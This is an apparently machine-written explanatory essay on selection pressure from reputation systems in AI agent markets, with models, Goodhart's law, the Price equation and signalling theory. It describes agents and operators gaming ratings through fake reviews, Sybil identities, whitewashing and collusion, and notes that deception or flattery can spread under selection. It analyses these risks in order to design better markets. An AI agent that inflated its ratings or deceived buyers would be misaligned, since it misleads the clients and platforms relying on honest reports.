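# Selection pressure from reputation systems on populations of AI agents

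## How ratings decide which AI agents get work and which are copied

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone. It can search the web, write code, call other software and pay for what it uses. Agents now sell services on online markets, to people and to one another. Buyers seldom know the sellers, so many of these markets use a reputation system, which collects reports on past behaviour, combines them into a score and shows the score to those choosing a partner. eBay's feedback scores are a familiar example for human sellers.

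Scores influence routing, the decision about which agent gets a job, which may be made by a platform, a person or another agent. The chosen agent earns money for its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, so operators have good reason to copy agents that earn money and shut down those that do not. Ratings therefore help buyers choose an agent and, over thousands of jobs, also change which kinds of agent are common. Whether that change is welcome depends on what raises a score. The agents that spread should be those that get high scores most cheaply, whether through careful work or fake reviews.

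### One job, from search to score

Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a contract translated from Portuguese into English. It queries a market's search service and gets a ranked list of translation agents. The order may depend on how well each agent's description fits the query, on its price and on its past scores. The purchasing agent picks one near the top.

When strangers trade, whoever pays or delivers first can lose out. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for agent commerce on the Ethereum blockchain, addresses this with escrow. The client locks the payment in a program that neither side controls. The provider then submits the work, and an evaluator named at the start accepts or rejects it. The program pays the provider if the work is accepted and refunds the client if it is rejected or the deadline is missed. The evaluator can be a third party, an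 automated check or the client itself.

Crapis and colleagues recommend reporting the verdict on a job to ERC-8004, a public registry of agents' identities and feedback. A completed job would count as a positive signal about the provider, and a rejected one as negative or neutral, depending on the reason and on who rejected it. They also describe an optional check that stops clients from assigning work to any provider below a reputation threshold, so that past verdicts help decide which providers can get new work.

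The formula that a reputation system uses to combine clients' opinions can change which agent gets the next job. Schlosser, Voss and Brückner (2006), in *On the Simulation of Global Reputation Systems*, call a single opinion about one transaction a rating and the formula that combines ratings a metric. Suppose the clients of two translation agents leave +1 for good work and −1 for bad. The first agent has done 200 jobs and botched 20 of them, while the second has done 50 and botched none. A metric that adds up the ratings gives the first agent 160 and the second 50. A metric that averages them gives 0.8 and 1.0, which reverses the order. Schlosser and colleagues criticize additive scores of the kind eBay used because an agent can cheat in a small enough fraction of its deals and still see its reputation grow. They also point out that eBay's score ignored the value of the goods, so a seller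 could build a record on cheap items, and that a buyer can learn little about an agent's work in one field from its record in another.

### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Ratings exist because buyers lack two kinds of information. The first is what the seller is capable of. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection, a term unrelated to selection in a population. Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, give the example of a computer with a slow connection on a file-sharing network. It cannot do better, and others want to know this before relying on it. The second kind of information is how hard the seller will try, and the resulting problem is called moral hazard. A seller has a reason to cut costs if buyers can judge quality only after paying.

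Language-model agents present both problems. A buyer usually cannot see which model an agent runs on or how good its instructions are. The buyer also cannot see whether the agent ran a second check, or whether its operator switched to a cheaper model for clients unlikely to notice.

Ratings help with hidden quality by sorting good agents from bad, and with hidden effort because a lazy agent risks losing future work. Hazard and Singh note that most real settings mix the two. Drawing on earlier work by Resnick and colleagues, they give three conditions for reputation to work: agents must be long-lived, someone must capture and distribute the ratings, and past ratings must guide later decisions. The first condition is hard to meet with software agents, since a new account can cost almost nothing. Hazard and Singh describe every reputation system by two functions. One updates an agent's reputation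 after it acts, and the other gives the reward an agent can expect at its current reputation. If that reward is flat, so that a well-rated agent gets no more work and no better prices than a badly rated one, the third condition fails, and ratings neither sort agents nor discourage laziness.

### What selection needs

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants survive and multiply more than others. Biologists usually list three requirements: members of the population must differ (variation), copies must resemble their originals (heredity), and some variants must leave more copies than others because of how they differ (differential propagation).

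Agents vary in their models, tools and prompts (the standing instructions an operator writes). One of two translation agents, for example, might check legal terms against a dictionary. Heredity comes from copying. An operator who duplicates an agent's prompt and tool settings gets a near-exact replica. A rival who obtains a successful prompt can do the same, so an agent and its copy may have different owners. Replacing the underlying model weakens the resemblance, because the same prompt can produce different behavior on a new model.

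Selection among agents depends on operators running more copies of the agents that make money and shutting down those that don't. *Diagon* (2026), a test market for language-model agents, builds this step into its rules. Agents bid for contracts, and those offering the work screen bids on price, reputation and proposed approach. At regular intervals, the market deactivates the poorest agent and copies the wealthiest. Reputation therefore affects which agents are copied by helping them win contracts and build wealth. Real operators are less consistent, and some will keep a loss-making agent running for publicity or never look at the figures.

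Software also differs from animals in that a successful agent can grow without multiplying. One agent can take thousands of jobs at once under a single name and keep its rating, while a copy under a new name starts with no record. A type's share of jobs is therefore often a better measure of how common it has become than its number of listings.

Selection can spread traits that nobody meant to reward. If the most accurate translation agents happen to run on a model that also flatters clients, selecting for accuracy spreads flattery too. Flattery is then a correlated trait, one that changes under selection because it is linked to the rewarded trait.

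### Identity, agent and operator

An identity is the account, address or token to which ratings attach. An agent is the working combination of model, prompt and tools. Agents and identities do not always correspond one to one. *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings* (2026), a count of jobs on the blockchain market Virtuals by the data-indexing company RNWY, notes that one agent may operate through several wallet addresses. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of payments to online services, describes the opposite case, in which several agents share one address as a treasury, which mixes their histories.

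The effect of selection depends on whether it removes an identity, an agent or an operator. When a market delists a badly rated identity, the same prompt and model may return the next day under another name. When an operator permanently closes an agent, the bad prompt is removed too. When an operator goes bankrupt, all of its agents disappear, including the good ones. An operator that can easily create new identities can prosper even as the market removes each one, and in that case strict delisting favours operators who are good at replacing identities.

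### Selection and adaptation

Adaptation occurs when an existing agent or operator changes its behaviour in response to incentives. A hypothetical market has 100 translation agents with equal workloads. Fifty run a second check and produce acceptable work 95% of the time. The other fifty skip the check and do so 75% of the time, so the market average is 85%.

Now suppose operators close 25 of the agents that skip the second check and launch 25 copies of agents that run it. The average rises to 90% through selection, because the mix of agents has changed but no surviving agent behaves differently. If the operators of those 25 agents instead keep them running and switch the check on because poor ratings were losing them work, the average also rises to 90%, but through adaptation. A platform has to follow individual agents over time to tell the two apart, because the average is the same in both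 cases. The difference matters because operators who switched the check on to protect a rating can switch it off when the rating stops mattering, or for clients who never leave ratings.

Routing work to an agent can raise both its skill and its rating. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which agents start with the same skill, 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the tasks is to decode a substitution cipher, and in the interactive version each paid attempt reveals one more correct symbol, which the agent keeps in memory. An agent that wins early jobs, perhaps by luck, gets better at the work and earns a higher rating. That rating is accurate, but the agent is better partly because it was given those early jobs.

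### Raising a score without better work

Gaming means raising a rating by means other than doing better work. In collusion, separate parties coordinate their ratings or conduct at the expense of others, as when a group agrees to give one member high marks. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain influence, for example to rate its own agent. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Schlosser and colleagues observe that whitewashing is advantageous whenever a newcomer's starting score is better than the worst score a veteran can have, but starting everyone at the lowest score puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

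Gaming can spread through adaptation, when honest operators learn to buy reviews, or through selection, when operators who always bought reviews crowd out those who never did.

Some designs back the score with a stake, a deposit that an agent or operator loses if someone establishes misconduct. A warrant is a stake attached to one claim, such as "this translation omits no clause". A buyer can challenge the claim and collect the stake if the claim is false.

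### Selection pressures as a research question

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI systems fail. They liken training a single model to the development of one organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy to the forces that determine survival and replication. Training was the most visible pressure when they wrote, but they thought that discarding and replacing agents according to their performance after release "could become more relevant in future". Whether any of this is evolution in the strict sense is disputed.

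Hammond and colleagues are mainly concerned with competition on relative performance. Where one agent's loss is another's gain, traits such as deception, aggression and spite may be advantageous. This concern applies to ratings because a ranked list is relative, so an agent can climb it by improving or by damaging the agents above it. Hammond and colleagues leave open whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict than rewarding absolute performance. They recommend simulations and evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread when the success of each depends on how common the others are. They also consider the intensity of selection, meaning how quickly successful behaviour displaces the rest, crucial for predicting outcomes. The experiments they discuss on selection use social dilemmas and simulated games, so applying the results to rating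 markets is an extrapolation.

### Agent markets in late 2026

Ratings steer less work than descriptions of these markets might suggest. Several markets aimed at businesses rely on vetting. The software company monday.com built Agentalent.ai, whose home page, *The marketplace for Marketing services by AI Agents*, offers fixed-price jobs by "verified" agents, some with a grade such as "certified gold". Certification is also the selling point of a market for IT and security departments, reported in November in *Atomicwork launches certified AI coworker marketplace for enterprise IT and security* (Dotson, 2026). Agentverse, an open platform, listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, and users find them by keyword and semantic search. Dey and Viradecha, who audited the platform, present trust-weighted discovery as something for it to build in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026).

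Virtuals comes closest to the textbook picture. According to Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol*, a customer case study, the market has more than 1,300 agents, and its search index includes success rates, ratings and reviews, and the number of distinct buyers. One of the evaluators is a language model that compares each request with the finished work. Outside firms also offer scores. HOL's *Discovering Virtuals Agents with Registry Broker* advertises a 0-to-100 trust score for software that picks agents automatically. These sources don't show how much weight buyers give to ratings. RNWY counted 3.2 million jobs created, though not necessarily completed, on Virtuals by March 2026. A single provider address had received over two-fifths of them, and RNWY suspects it belongs to a heavily used utility agent. RNWY also reports that the top five agents on a rival's trust leaderboard all scored 100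 despite very different volumes of work, so the score can't help a buyer choose among them.

Virtuals also pays directly for agents to spread. SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce* describes payments of up to $1 million a month to agents that sell services on Virtuals, on the reasoning that revenue should amplify agents with measurable output. In *The machine as buyer*, the trade outlet Forkast objects that such payments make it profitable to fake commerce.

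The largest body of data comes from x402, a protocol through which a web service answers a request with a price and the buyer's software pays on the spot. Many of the sellers are ordinary data services, not agents. Coinbase runs a catalogue of more than 23,000 x402 resources, which selects among identities by usage instead of ratings. Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* lists the ranking signals as distinct buyers, number of payments, recency of use and quality of the listing's description. Clients' opinions of the work are not among them. A search returns at most 20 results, new listings rank low until they attract use, and a listing that goes 30 days without a payment drops out of the catalogue.

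Usage carries some information about quality, since disappointed buyers can stay away, but few buyers on x402 return. Ramji and colleagues found that of 136,646 buyers active in a 90-day window, only 3,656 paid for anything in the following 30 days. Among the 813 who then tried an established provider new to them, a ranking by number of distinct buyers put the chosen provider first only 3.7% of the time, but above a random alternative about 81% of the time. Popularity and choice are therefore correlated, but this doesn't prove that the ranking caused the choice. Explicit ratings are even scarcer, and Ramji and colleagues cite fewer than 4,000 voluntary ones recorded on blockchains.

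The sums are also small. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic.Market* reports more than 165 million x402 transactions to date, worth about $50 million. Ramji and colleagues counted 66 million payments worth $6.1 million over 157 days of 2026, after removing self-payments. The median payment was one cent, and the total averages about $120 for each of the 50,390 providers in their data. At that scale, rankings may well decide which listings stay visible, but few operators' survival can yet depend on them.

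## When routing by rating favours agents that game it

When operators can raise a rating by gaming it, selection by reputation can spread agents that do worse work. Some designers of agent networks expect such selection to raise quality on its own. *Fortytwo* (2025), which describes a network of AI models that rank one another's answers, predicts that good nodes will earn more, poor ones will drop out and average capability will rise. On this view, even attacks help, because they speed up the removal of weak nodes. These improvements would follow if good work were the only way to get a good rating.

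A small illustrative model gives the conditions under which routing by rating favours agents that game it. Its inputs are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates from a real market.

### A model with two types of agent

A market has many honest agents and many gamers. Honest agents do acceptable work 90% of the time and have a rating of 0.90. Gamers do acceptable work 60% of the time but raise their rating by 0.25, to 0.85, through gaming, for example with reviews from accounts their operators control. Because they skimp on the work, gamers make twice the profit per job, even after paying for the reviews.

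Suppose the number of jobs an agent gets is proportional to exp(b × rating), where b measures how steeply routing responds to ratings. If b is zero, buyers ignore ratings. At b = 10, a rating lead of 0.10 brings 2.7 times as many jobs, and at b = 20 it brings 7.4 times as many. Economists call this rule the logit model and computer scientists call it softmax. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses it to represent an AI shopping agent.

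The number of agents of each type in the next round is proportional to the current number, times jobs per agent, times profit per job. A round is however long operators take to turn profits into copies. This is the usual calculation in evolutionary theory. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) writes it as q′ = q × w/w̄, meaning that a type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by average fitness. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, uses a similar rule in which shares grow with the exponential of the payoff.

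Dividing the gamers' growth by the honest agents' growth cancels the total number of jobs and the size of the population. What remains is the factor by which the odds of gamers (gamers per honest agent) change each round:

exp(b × (gamer's rating − honest rating)) × (gamer's profit per job ÷ honest profit per job)

The odds rise if this factor exceeds 1. Taking logarithms, gamers spread when

b × (gamer's rating − honest rating) + ln(gamer's profit per job ÷ honest profit per job) > 0.

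Profit here is net of everything the gamer spends on gaming. With b = 10, the rating gap contributes 10 × (−0.05) = −0.5 and the profit ratio contributes ln 2 = 0.693. The log-odds of gamers therefore rise by 0.193 a round, which raises the odds by about 21%. Each gamer gets 39% fewer jobs than an honest agent but makes twice the profit on each one.

Gamers grow from 1% of the population to 50% in about 24 rounds, but they are hard to notice early because they are still only 9% after 12 rounds. Ratings also give little warning. Over the 24 rounds, the average quality of a completed job falls from 0.90 to 0.79, while the average rating of the agent doing it falls only from 0.90 to 0.88.

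### Why steeper routing can help or harm

Making ratings count for more curbs gamers only if their inflated ratings stay below those of honest agents. In the example, gamers inflate their ratings by 0.25. At b = 20 the rating gap then contributes −1.0, which outweighs their profit advantage, so their share of the population shrinks. But if they can inflate their ratings by 0.35, they outrank honest agents, and steeper routing speeds up their spread.

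| Inflation | Gamer's rating | Odds of gamers each round, b = 10 | Odds of gamers each round, b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | × 1.21 | × 0.74 |
| 0.35 | 0.95 | × 3.30 | × 5.44 |

Raising the steepness b helps whichever type has the higher rating, because b multiplies the rating gap but doesn't change the profit ratio. If honest agents are rated higher, a b above about 14 is enough to cancel the gamers' double profit. No value of b will stop gamers when they are rated higher, and at b = 20 they grow from 1% to half of the population in about three rounds.

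By the same condition, a gamer needs to inflate its rating by the gap in true quality minus ln(profit ratio)/b. This is 0.23 at b = 10 and 0.27 at b = 20, and it approaches the full quality gap of 0.30 as routing gets steeper. Below b = 2.3 the required inflation is negative, so careless agents spread without gaming because buyers hardly care about ratings. A market can therefore go wrong with flat routing, which rewards cheap work, or with steep routing, which rewards the agents best at inflating their ratings.

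Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how steeply AI buyers' choices depend on ratings. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, they asked three models to choose among eight products on a mock shopping page, varied the ratings, prices and positions at random, and fitted the choices with the same exponential rule. An extra star added 4.9 to the exponent for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.3 for GPT-4.1. If one to five stars corresponds to a range of 0 to 1, b is about 20, 22 and 33 respectively. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they come from 2025 models shopping for things like staplers and toothpaste.

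The steepness also varies. In another test, Allouah and colleagues gave one of eight otherwise identical listings an extra tenth of a star. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it about 71% of the time, whereas the fitted rule implies about 19%. A small lead seems to matter far more when the options don't otherwise differ, which may be common in markets where many agents run on the same few models.

People probably respond less strongly to ratings than AI models do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people pairs of products to choose between. A higher rating raised people's chance of choosing a product by only 5 percentage points. The models' responses to ratings, prices, order and sales nudges were often three to ten times as large as people's. Routing may therefore depend more strongly on ratings as software takes over the buying, which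 helps only where honest agents are rated higher than those that game the ratings.

AI buyers also respond strongly to things other than ratings. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* assigns up to 1.30 units of appeal to a product's position on the page and only about 0.15 to the usual variation in quality and price. When Allouah and colleagues let a seller's agent rewrite a product description, market share rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments, with no change to the product or its rating. In the two-type model, any such advantage adds a term to the exponent, and a careless agent can use it to make up for a lower score.

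### Choosing the top agent out of 100

Some buyers take the first agent on the list, which is the limiting case of very steep routing. Suppose 100 agents have normally distributed quality with mean 0 and variance 1, and each agent's rating is its quality plus an independent normal term.

If the second term is noise with variance 1, ratings have variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. On average, the highest of 100 normal draws is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating is about 3.5. Quality and noise vary equally, so each accounts for half of the top rating. The top-rated agent's expected quality is about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if ratings were perfect and 0 for an agent picked at random.

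If the second term is gaming skill with variance 4, ratings have variance 5 and the highest is about 5.6. Quality accounts for a fifth of the variance, so the top-rated agent's rating is expected to reflect about 1.1 of quality and about 4.5 of gaming.

A buyer with one contract to translate would still do well to follow this ranking, because 1.1 is much better than average. Noise and gaming differ more when operators copy the winner. Copies of the lucky winner don't inherit its luck, so their expected quality is 1.8 and their ratings will average 1.8 too, and buyers soon correct their overestimate. Copies of the gamer inherit its gaming skill along with its quality, so they keep scoring 5.6 and buyers can't detect the gaming from their ratings.

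Both calculations assume that quality and gaming are independent. If operators divert effort from the work to gaming, the two are negatively correlated, and the result can be much worse. With the same variances and a correlation of −0.75, the winner's expected quality is about −0.9, so a buyer would do better to pick at random. Expected quality becomes negative once the correlation falls below −0.5. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the general problem without assuming independence.

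### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen, and rating systems are vulnerable to all four.

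*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect in the noise example above, where choosing a high score also means choosing a large error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, calls it the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Both are partly right. A buyer who knows how noisy the ratings are can halve the winner's 3.5 and expect a quality of about 1.8. But halving every rating leaves the order unchanged, so the same agent wins. The correction changes the choice only when some ratings are noisier than others, such as when one agent has five reviews and another has 500.

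*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure works in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. This danger doesn't show up in the example because very large amounts of gaming are so rare under a normal curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, which is the tail of the gap's distribution. With a long tail, pushing harder on the measure can become useless or harmful. A market could have such a tail if most operators gamed a little and a few controlled thousands of reviewing accounts. Searching a larger pool would then mostly turn up those few operators.

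*Causal* Goodhart arises when the party in charge changes the score or one of its causes. A platform that gives all newcomers a starting score of 0.8 to help them find work makes those scores uninformative. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves other parties with their own goals, such as operators who buy reviews because the platform routes by rating. Someone has to invent the trick, but it can then spread without anyone else planning it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as one form of pressure on a measure.

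Strong selection can also do harm without gaming. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which each individual inherits a fitness but survives according to a visible trait equal to that fitness plus noise. Letting fewer individuals reproduce speeds up improvement only up to a point. Beyond it, the survivors are mostly lucky, the best individuals don't stand out from the rest, and improvement slows.

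In the large-population theory, the best number of parents is about the square root of the population when the noise is three times as large as the new inherited variation in each generation. In a market of 10,000 agents, that would mean copying the top 100 rather than the top 10. The reversal disappears when the noise is smaller than the inherited variation. Copying only the very highest-rated agents is therefore risky in a market with only a handful of reviews per agent, even if every review is honest.

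### The Price equation

The two-type model tracks shares of a population. To find out what happens to average quality in any population, with any number of types, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970. In the form given by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is the trait of interest, such as an agent's quality. An agent's fitness w is its number of descendants divided by the average number, and an agent that survives counts as its own descendant. Δz is the average z of an agent's descendants minus the agent's own z. The new population average of z is the mean of w × (z + Δz), and the old one is the mean of z. Subtracting the old average from the new one leaves two terms. The first is the mean of w × z minus the mean of z, which equals the covariance of w and z because w averages 1. The second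 is the mean of w × Δz.

The covariance term measures selection and is positive when better agents leave more copies. The other term, which Gardner calls transmission, covers every change between an agent and its descendants, including changes in a surviving agent's behaviour. The equation therefore separates selection from adaptation. In the earlier market of 100 translation agents, the covariance term accounts for the whole five-point rise if operators replace careless agents with copies of careful ones. If they switch on the second check instead, the transmission term accounts for it.

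In the gaming example, ratings affect the outcome only through w. At b = 10 and with equal numbers of each type, gamers have a fitness of 1.10 and honest agents 0.90. The covariance between fitness and quality is −0.014, so average quality falls from 0.750 to 0.736 in one round. In the first round, when only 1% of agents were gamers, it fell by 0.0006. With inflation of 0.35, fitness still covaries negatively with quality but positively with ratings. The average rating therefore rises while the work gets worse, and a platform that tracks only ratings would conclude that selection was improving quality.

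Critics object that the Price equation is true by definition and so explains nothing. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer's remark that you win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is useful to someone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation defines selection rather than forecasting it. Frank also concedes that the equation alone can't follow a population over many rounds, because the covariance changes with the population's makeup and predicting its next value requires a fuller model. In a market, the equation is useful for identifying what to measure, which is the covariance between agents' independently checked quality and the number of copies made of each.

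### Careless methods can spread without cheating

The gamers in the model set out to deceive, but a population can deteriorate even when everyone in it is honest. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) show this in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* by simulating 100 research laboratories that never cheat but differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives. Labs that put in more effort work more slowly and run fewer studies. The simulated journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

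After each time step, the simulation draws ten labs and closes the oldest, then draws another ten and copies the one with the highest accumulated payoff. The copy inherits its parent's methods with occasional small changes. When the labs' ability to detect true effects was held constant, average effort fell and the share of false discoveries rose. Selection produced these changes, since no individual lab changed its methods in response to incentives.

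Smaldino and McElreath then tried replication, which serves as an audit in science. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, and forcing half of all studies to be replications only delayed the collapse.

A simpler simulation without copying suggests why. Careful labs had a false-positive rate of 5%, while hasty labs had a rate of 20% but started more studies. With enough replication, careful labs had higher payoffs on average, but the few hasty labs that weren't caught had the highest. Since the main simulation copies the best of ten labs, it favoured those lucky hasty labs over the typical careful lab.

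In a real market, a penalty can make gaming unprofitable on average and still fail to stop it if operators copy whichever agents top the leaderboard. To prevent this, audits would have to catch nearly all the gamers near the top, or operators would have to copy a wider range of agents. The two-type model doesn't capture this problem because it assumes that all agents of the same type earn the same amount.

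The parallel with agent markets has limits. A lab's payoff works like a reputation score that sums ratings, whereas an averaged score would not reward volume alone. Labs in the model can hide their negative results, whereas a client who gets a bad translation can complain. The comparison fits best where clients can't spot the errors, as with a contract translated into a language they don't read.

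### What happens when the assumptions fail

The two-type model assumes that types are fixed, copies are faithful, nobody catches gamers, and buyers never change how they use ratings.

Real operators can switch types, and if honest ones start gaming because it pays, gamers spread under the same condition but faster. Gamers can also adjust how much they inflate their ratings. At b = 20, the gamer that inflated by 0.25 was declining, but another 0.016 would be enough to reverse the decline. Steeper routing raises the reward for such adjustments, since an extra 0.01 of rating brings 10.5% more jobs at b = 10 and 22% more at b = 20. Whether operators raise their ratings through better work or fake reviews depends on which costs less, which is the central question in signalling theory.

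Copying is often unfaithful. A rival who copies a gamer's prompt doesn't get the accounts that write its reviews. If more than about 18% of gamers' copies turned out honest each round, gamers could not take hold at b = 10 with inflation of 0.25. Copying can also change quality directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% when a language model rewrote agents' prompts without selection, although with only ten runs that may have been chance. Such a change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, and it could offset or reinforce selection. The model here also gives each copy its parent's rating. Starting unrated would slow both types, but probably honest agents more, because gamers can fake a track record.

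Detection affects the calculation in the same way as failed copying. If a platform permanently removes a fixed share of gamers each round before operators copy them, it needs to catch more than 18% in the mild case (inflation of 0.25 and b = 10). With inflation of 0.35, it needs to catch 70% at b = 10 and 82% at b = 20. These figures assume that the platform never removes an honest agent and that the operators it catches do not return.

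As for demand, the total volume of work cancels out of the condition, so a slump that hits everyone equally makes no difference. A change in how buyers treat ratings does. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, let buyers respond to the mix of sellers. Good sellers deliver and bad ones take the money. The platform labels a good seller "good" with probability α and a bad seller "good" with probability β. Before the platform's commission c, a sale earns a good seller r and a bad seller 1, with r less than 1. While buyers trust only the "good" label, good sellers gain ground if

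α(r − c) > β(1 − c).

In logarithms this becomes ln(α/β) + ln((r − c)/(1 − c)) > 0, which again adds an advantage in reputation to a difference in profit per sale. When nearly all sellers are good, buyers stop paying attention to labels, and bad sellers prosper. As bad sellers multiply, buyers become choosy again, and good sellers recover. The market settles on a mixture in which the share of good sellers is (1 − β) ÷ (r(1 − α) + 1 − β). With α = 0.9, β = 0.3, r = 0.85 and a low commission, the share is 89%. So gamers need not take over as they do in the two-type model, but responsive buyers don't eliminate them either.

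The platform may be content with this. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find that a platform with a fixed commission earns more as β rises, because it also takes a cut of bad sellers' sales. If β rises too far, buyers lose trust and trade stops. Below that level, the platform gains from ratings that make bad sellers look better than they are, and in some cases it would even pay to make ratings less accurate. A platform that can set its own commission, however, may profit most by spending money on accurate ratings and charging sellers more.

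## When honest signals survive selection

A high rating is evidence of good work only if it is too expensive for careless operators to get. Economists and biologists study this problem as signalling. A signal is something a sender does to influence a receiver who can't observe the sender's quality, such as a graduate showing a degree to an employer or a peacock showing its tail to a peahen. In an agent market, operators are the senders, buyers are the receivers and a high rating is the signal.

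### What makes a signal worth trusting

Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* analyses a simple version of the standard model of job-market signalling, which the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. Able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1, and employers pay what they think a worker is worth. Education costs a less able worker e and an able worker e/2, and it doesn't have to make anyone more productive. Being taken for an able worker raises wages by 1, which covers the able worker's cost if e is below 2 and falls short of the less able worker's cost if e is above 1. So when e is between 1 and 2, only able workers get degrees, and employers are right to treat a degree as a sign of ability. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types send different signals and nobody gains by changing their behaviour while everyone else's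 stays the same.

For ratings, the condition is

cost of a high rating to a good agent < benefit of being chosen < cost of a high rating to a bad agent.

Biologists arrived at a similar idea separately. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals' signals are honest because they burden the animal that sends them, which he called the handicap principle. Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) compares the puny peacock with a short tail to a poor man who doesn't buy a Maserati. In 1990 Alan Grafen modeled the principle mathematically. In his model, the same increase in display reduces a weak male's chances of survival more than a strong male's, so tail length indicates quality at equilibrium.

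Suppose that a high rating brings an agent's operator extra work worth $1,000. A careful agent spends $400 on second checks to earn that rating. A careless agent could earn it by redoing rejected jobs until clients are satisfied, but this would cost $1,500. The careful agent's operator gains $600 and the careless agent's operator would lose $500, so only careful agents have high ratings.

Now suppose someone sells enough fake reviews to produce the same rating for $500. Nothing changes for the careful agent, but the careless one can make a $500 profit by buying its rating. Separation fails because the rating now costs careless agents less than they gain from being chosen.

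### Honest signals can be cheap

Signals stay honest because of the penalty a cheat would suffer, and honest signallers may lose almost nothing. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed this in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. Their result contradicts the suggestion, drawn from Zahavi's principle, that a trustworthy rating has to be a heavy burden on everyone who holds one. In their simplest example, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true quality without harm, but dies if it claims more. All animals then tell the truth, and none is harmed.

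The penalty doesn't have to be so extreme. An animal deciding how much quality to claim weighs the benefit of claiming slightly more against the added penalty. For the animal to be honest, these must balance at its true quality, which fixes the slope of the penalty curve at that point. Below that point the curve can be nearly flat, so the penalty for an honest claim can be arbitrarily small if the curve turns upward sharply enough where exaggeration begins.

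Lachmann and colleagues contrast peacocks with sparrows. A male sparrow's black bib signals fighting ability and takes very little to grow. Other birds can test that claim by starting a fight, and they attack males that exaggerate. A peahen can't check a male's genes before mating, so his signal has to be burdensome to produce. They therefore expect signals to be easy to produce where the two sides want the same thing or where receivers can verify the claim, and burdensome elsewhere. By that reasoning, ratings should be easier to keep honest for agents that write code, which a client can test, than for agents that translate contracts into languages the client can't read.

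Penalties imposed by receivers have another advantage. When a signal is hard to produce, senders keep looking for easier ways to produce it, such as buying fake reviews. They have less control over a penalty that comes from others. But these penalties also hurt honest senders when receivers make mistakes. If sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights too. A platform that sometimes fines honest agents for fraud would hurt them in the same way.

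For signals to stay honest, someone also has to catch the cheats. *Cheap signaling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of telling people that you are an accountant. The claim takes little effort to make and is usually honest because being caught lying would be embarrassing, but the social surveillance that creates this risk may take a lot of effort to maintain.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's principle altogether. They argue that costs paid by honest signallers are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. For example, careful and careless agents would both pay a $500 listing fee to get $1,000 of work, so the fee wouldn't be sufficient to keep signals honest. They also dispute the usual reading of Grafen's model, because males in the model invest efficiently according to their condition and don't waste resources to prove their quality.

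Signals can also be honest when their benefits, rather than their costs, differ between types of sender. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, so begging can be honest although it costs both the same. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) combine the two cases by saying that honesty depends on how the trade-off between costs and benefits differs from one sender to another.

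Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues defend a modern version of the handicap hypothesis in *Honest signalling made simple*. They regard costly and nearly cost-free honest signals as variants of one mechanism, in which the shape of the cost curve determines the cost to honest senders. Much of this dispute is about what "handicap" means, because both sides agree that the expected cost of deception keeps signals honest. Chisausky and colleagues cite evidence from paper wasps, whose facial markings indicate fighting ability. Weak wasps with the markings of strong ones suffer more aggression from other wasps.

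### Partly honest markets and rare mimics

Signals can keep some value even when cheating becomes profitable. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed in 2013 that a population can remain partly honest, in what biologists call a hybrid equilibrium. According to Quanta Magazine's account of their result, good senders always signal, bad senders sometimes do, and receivers sometimes don't respond.

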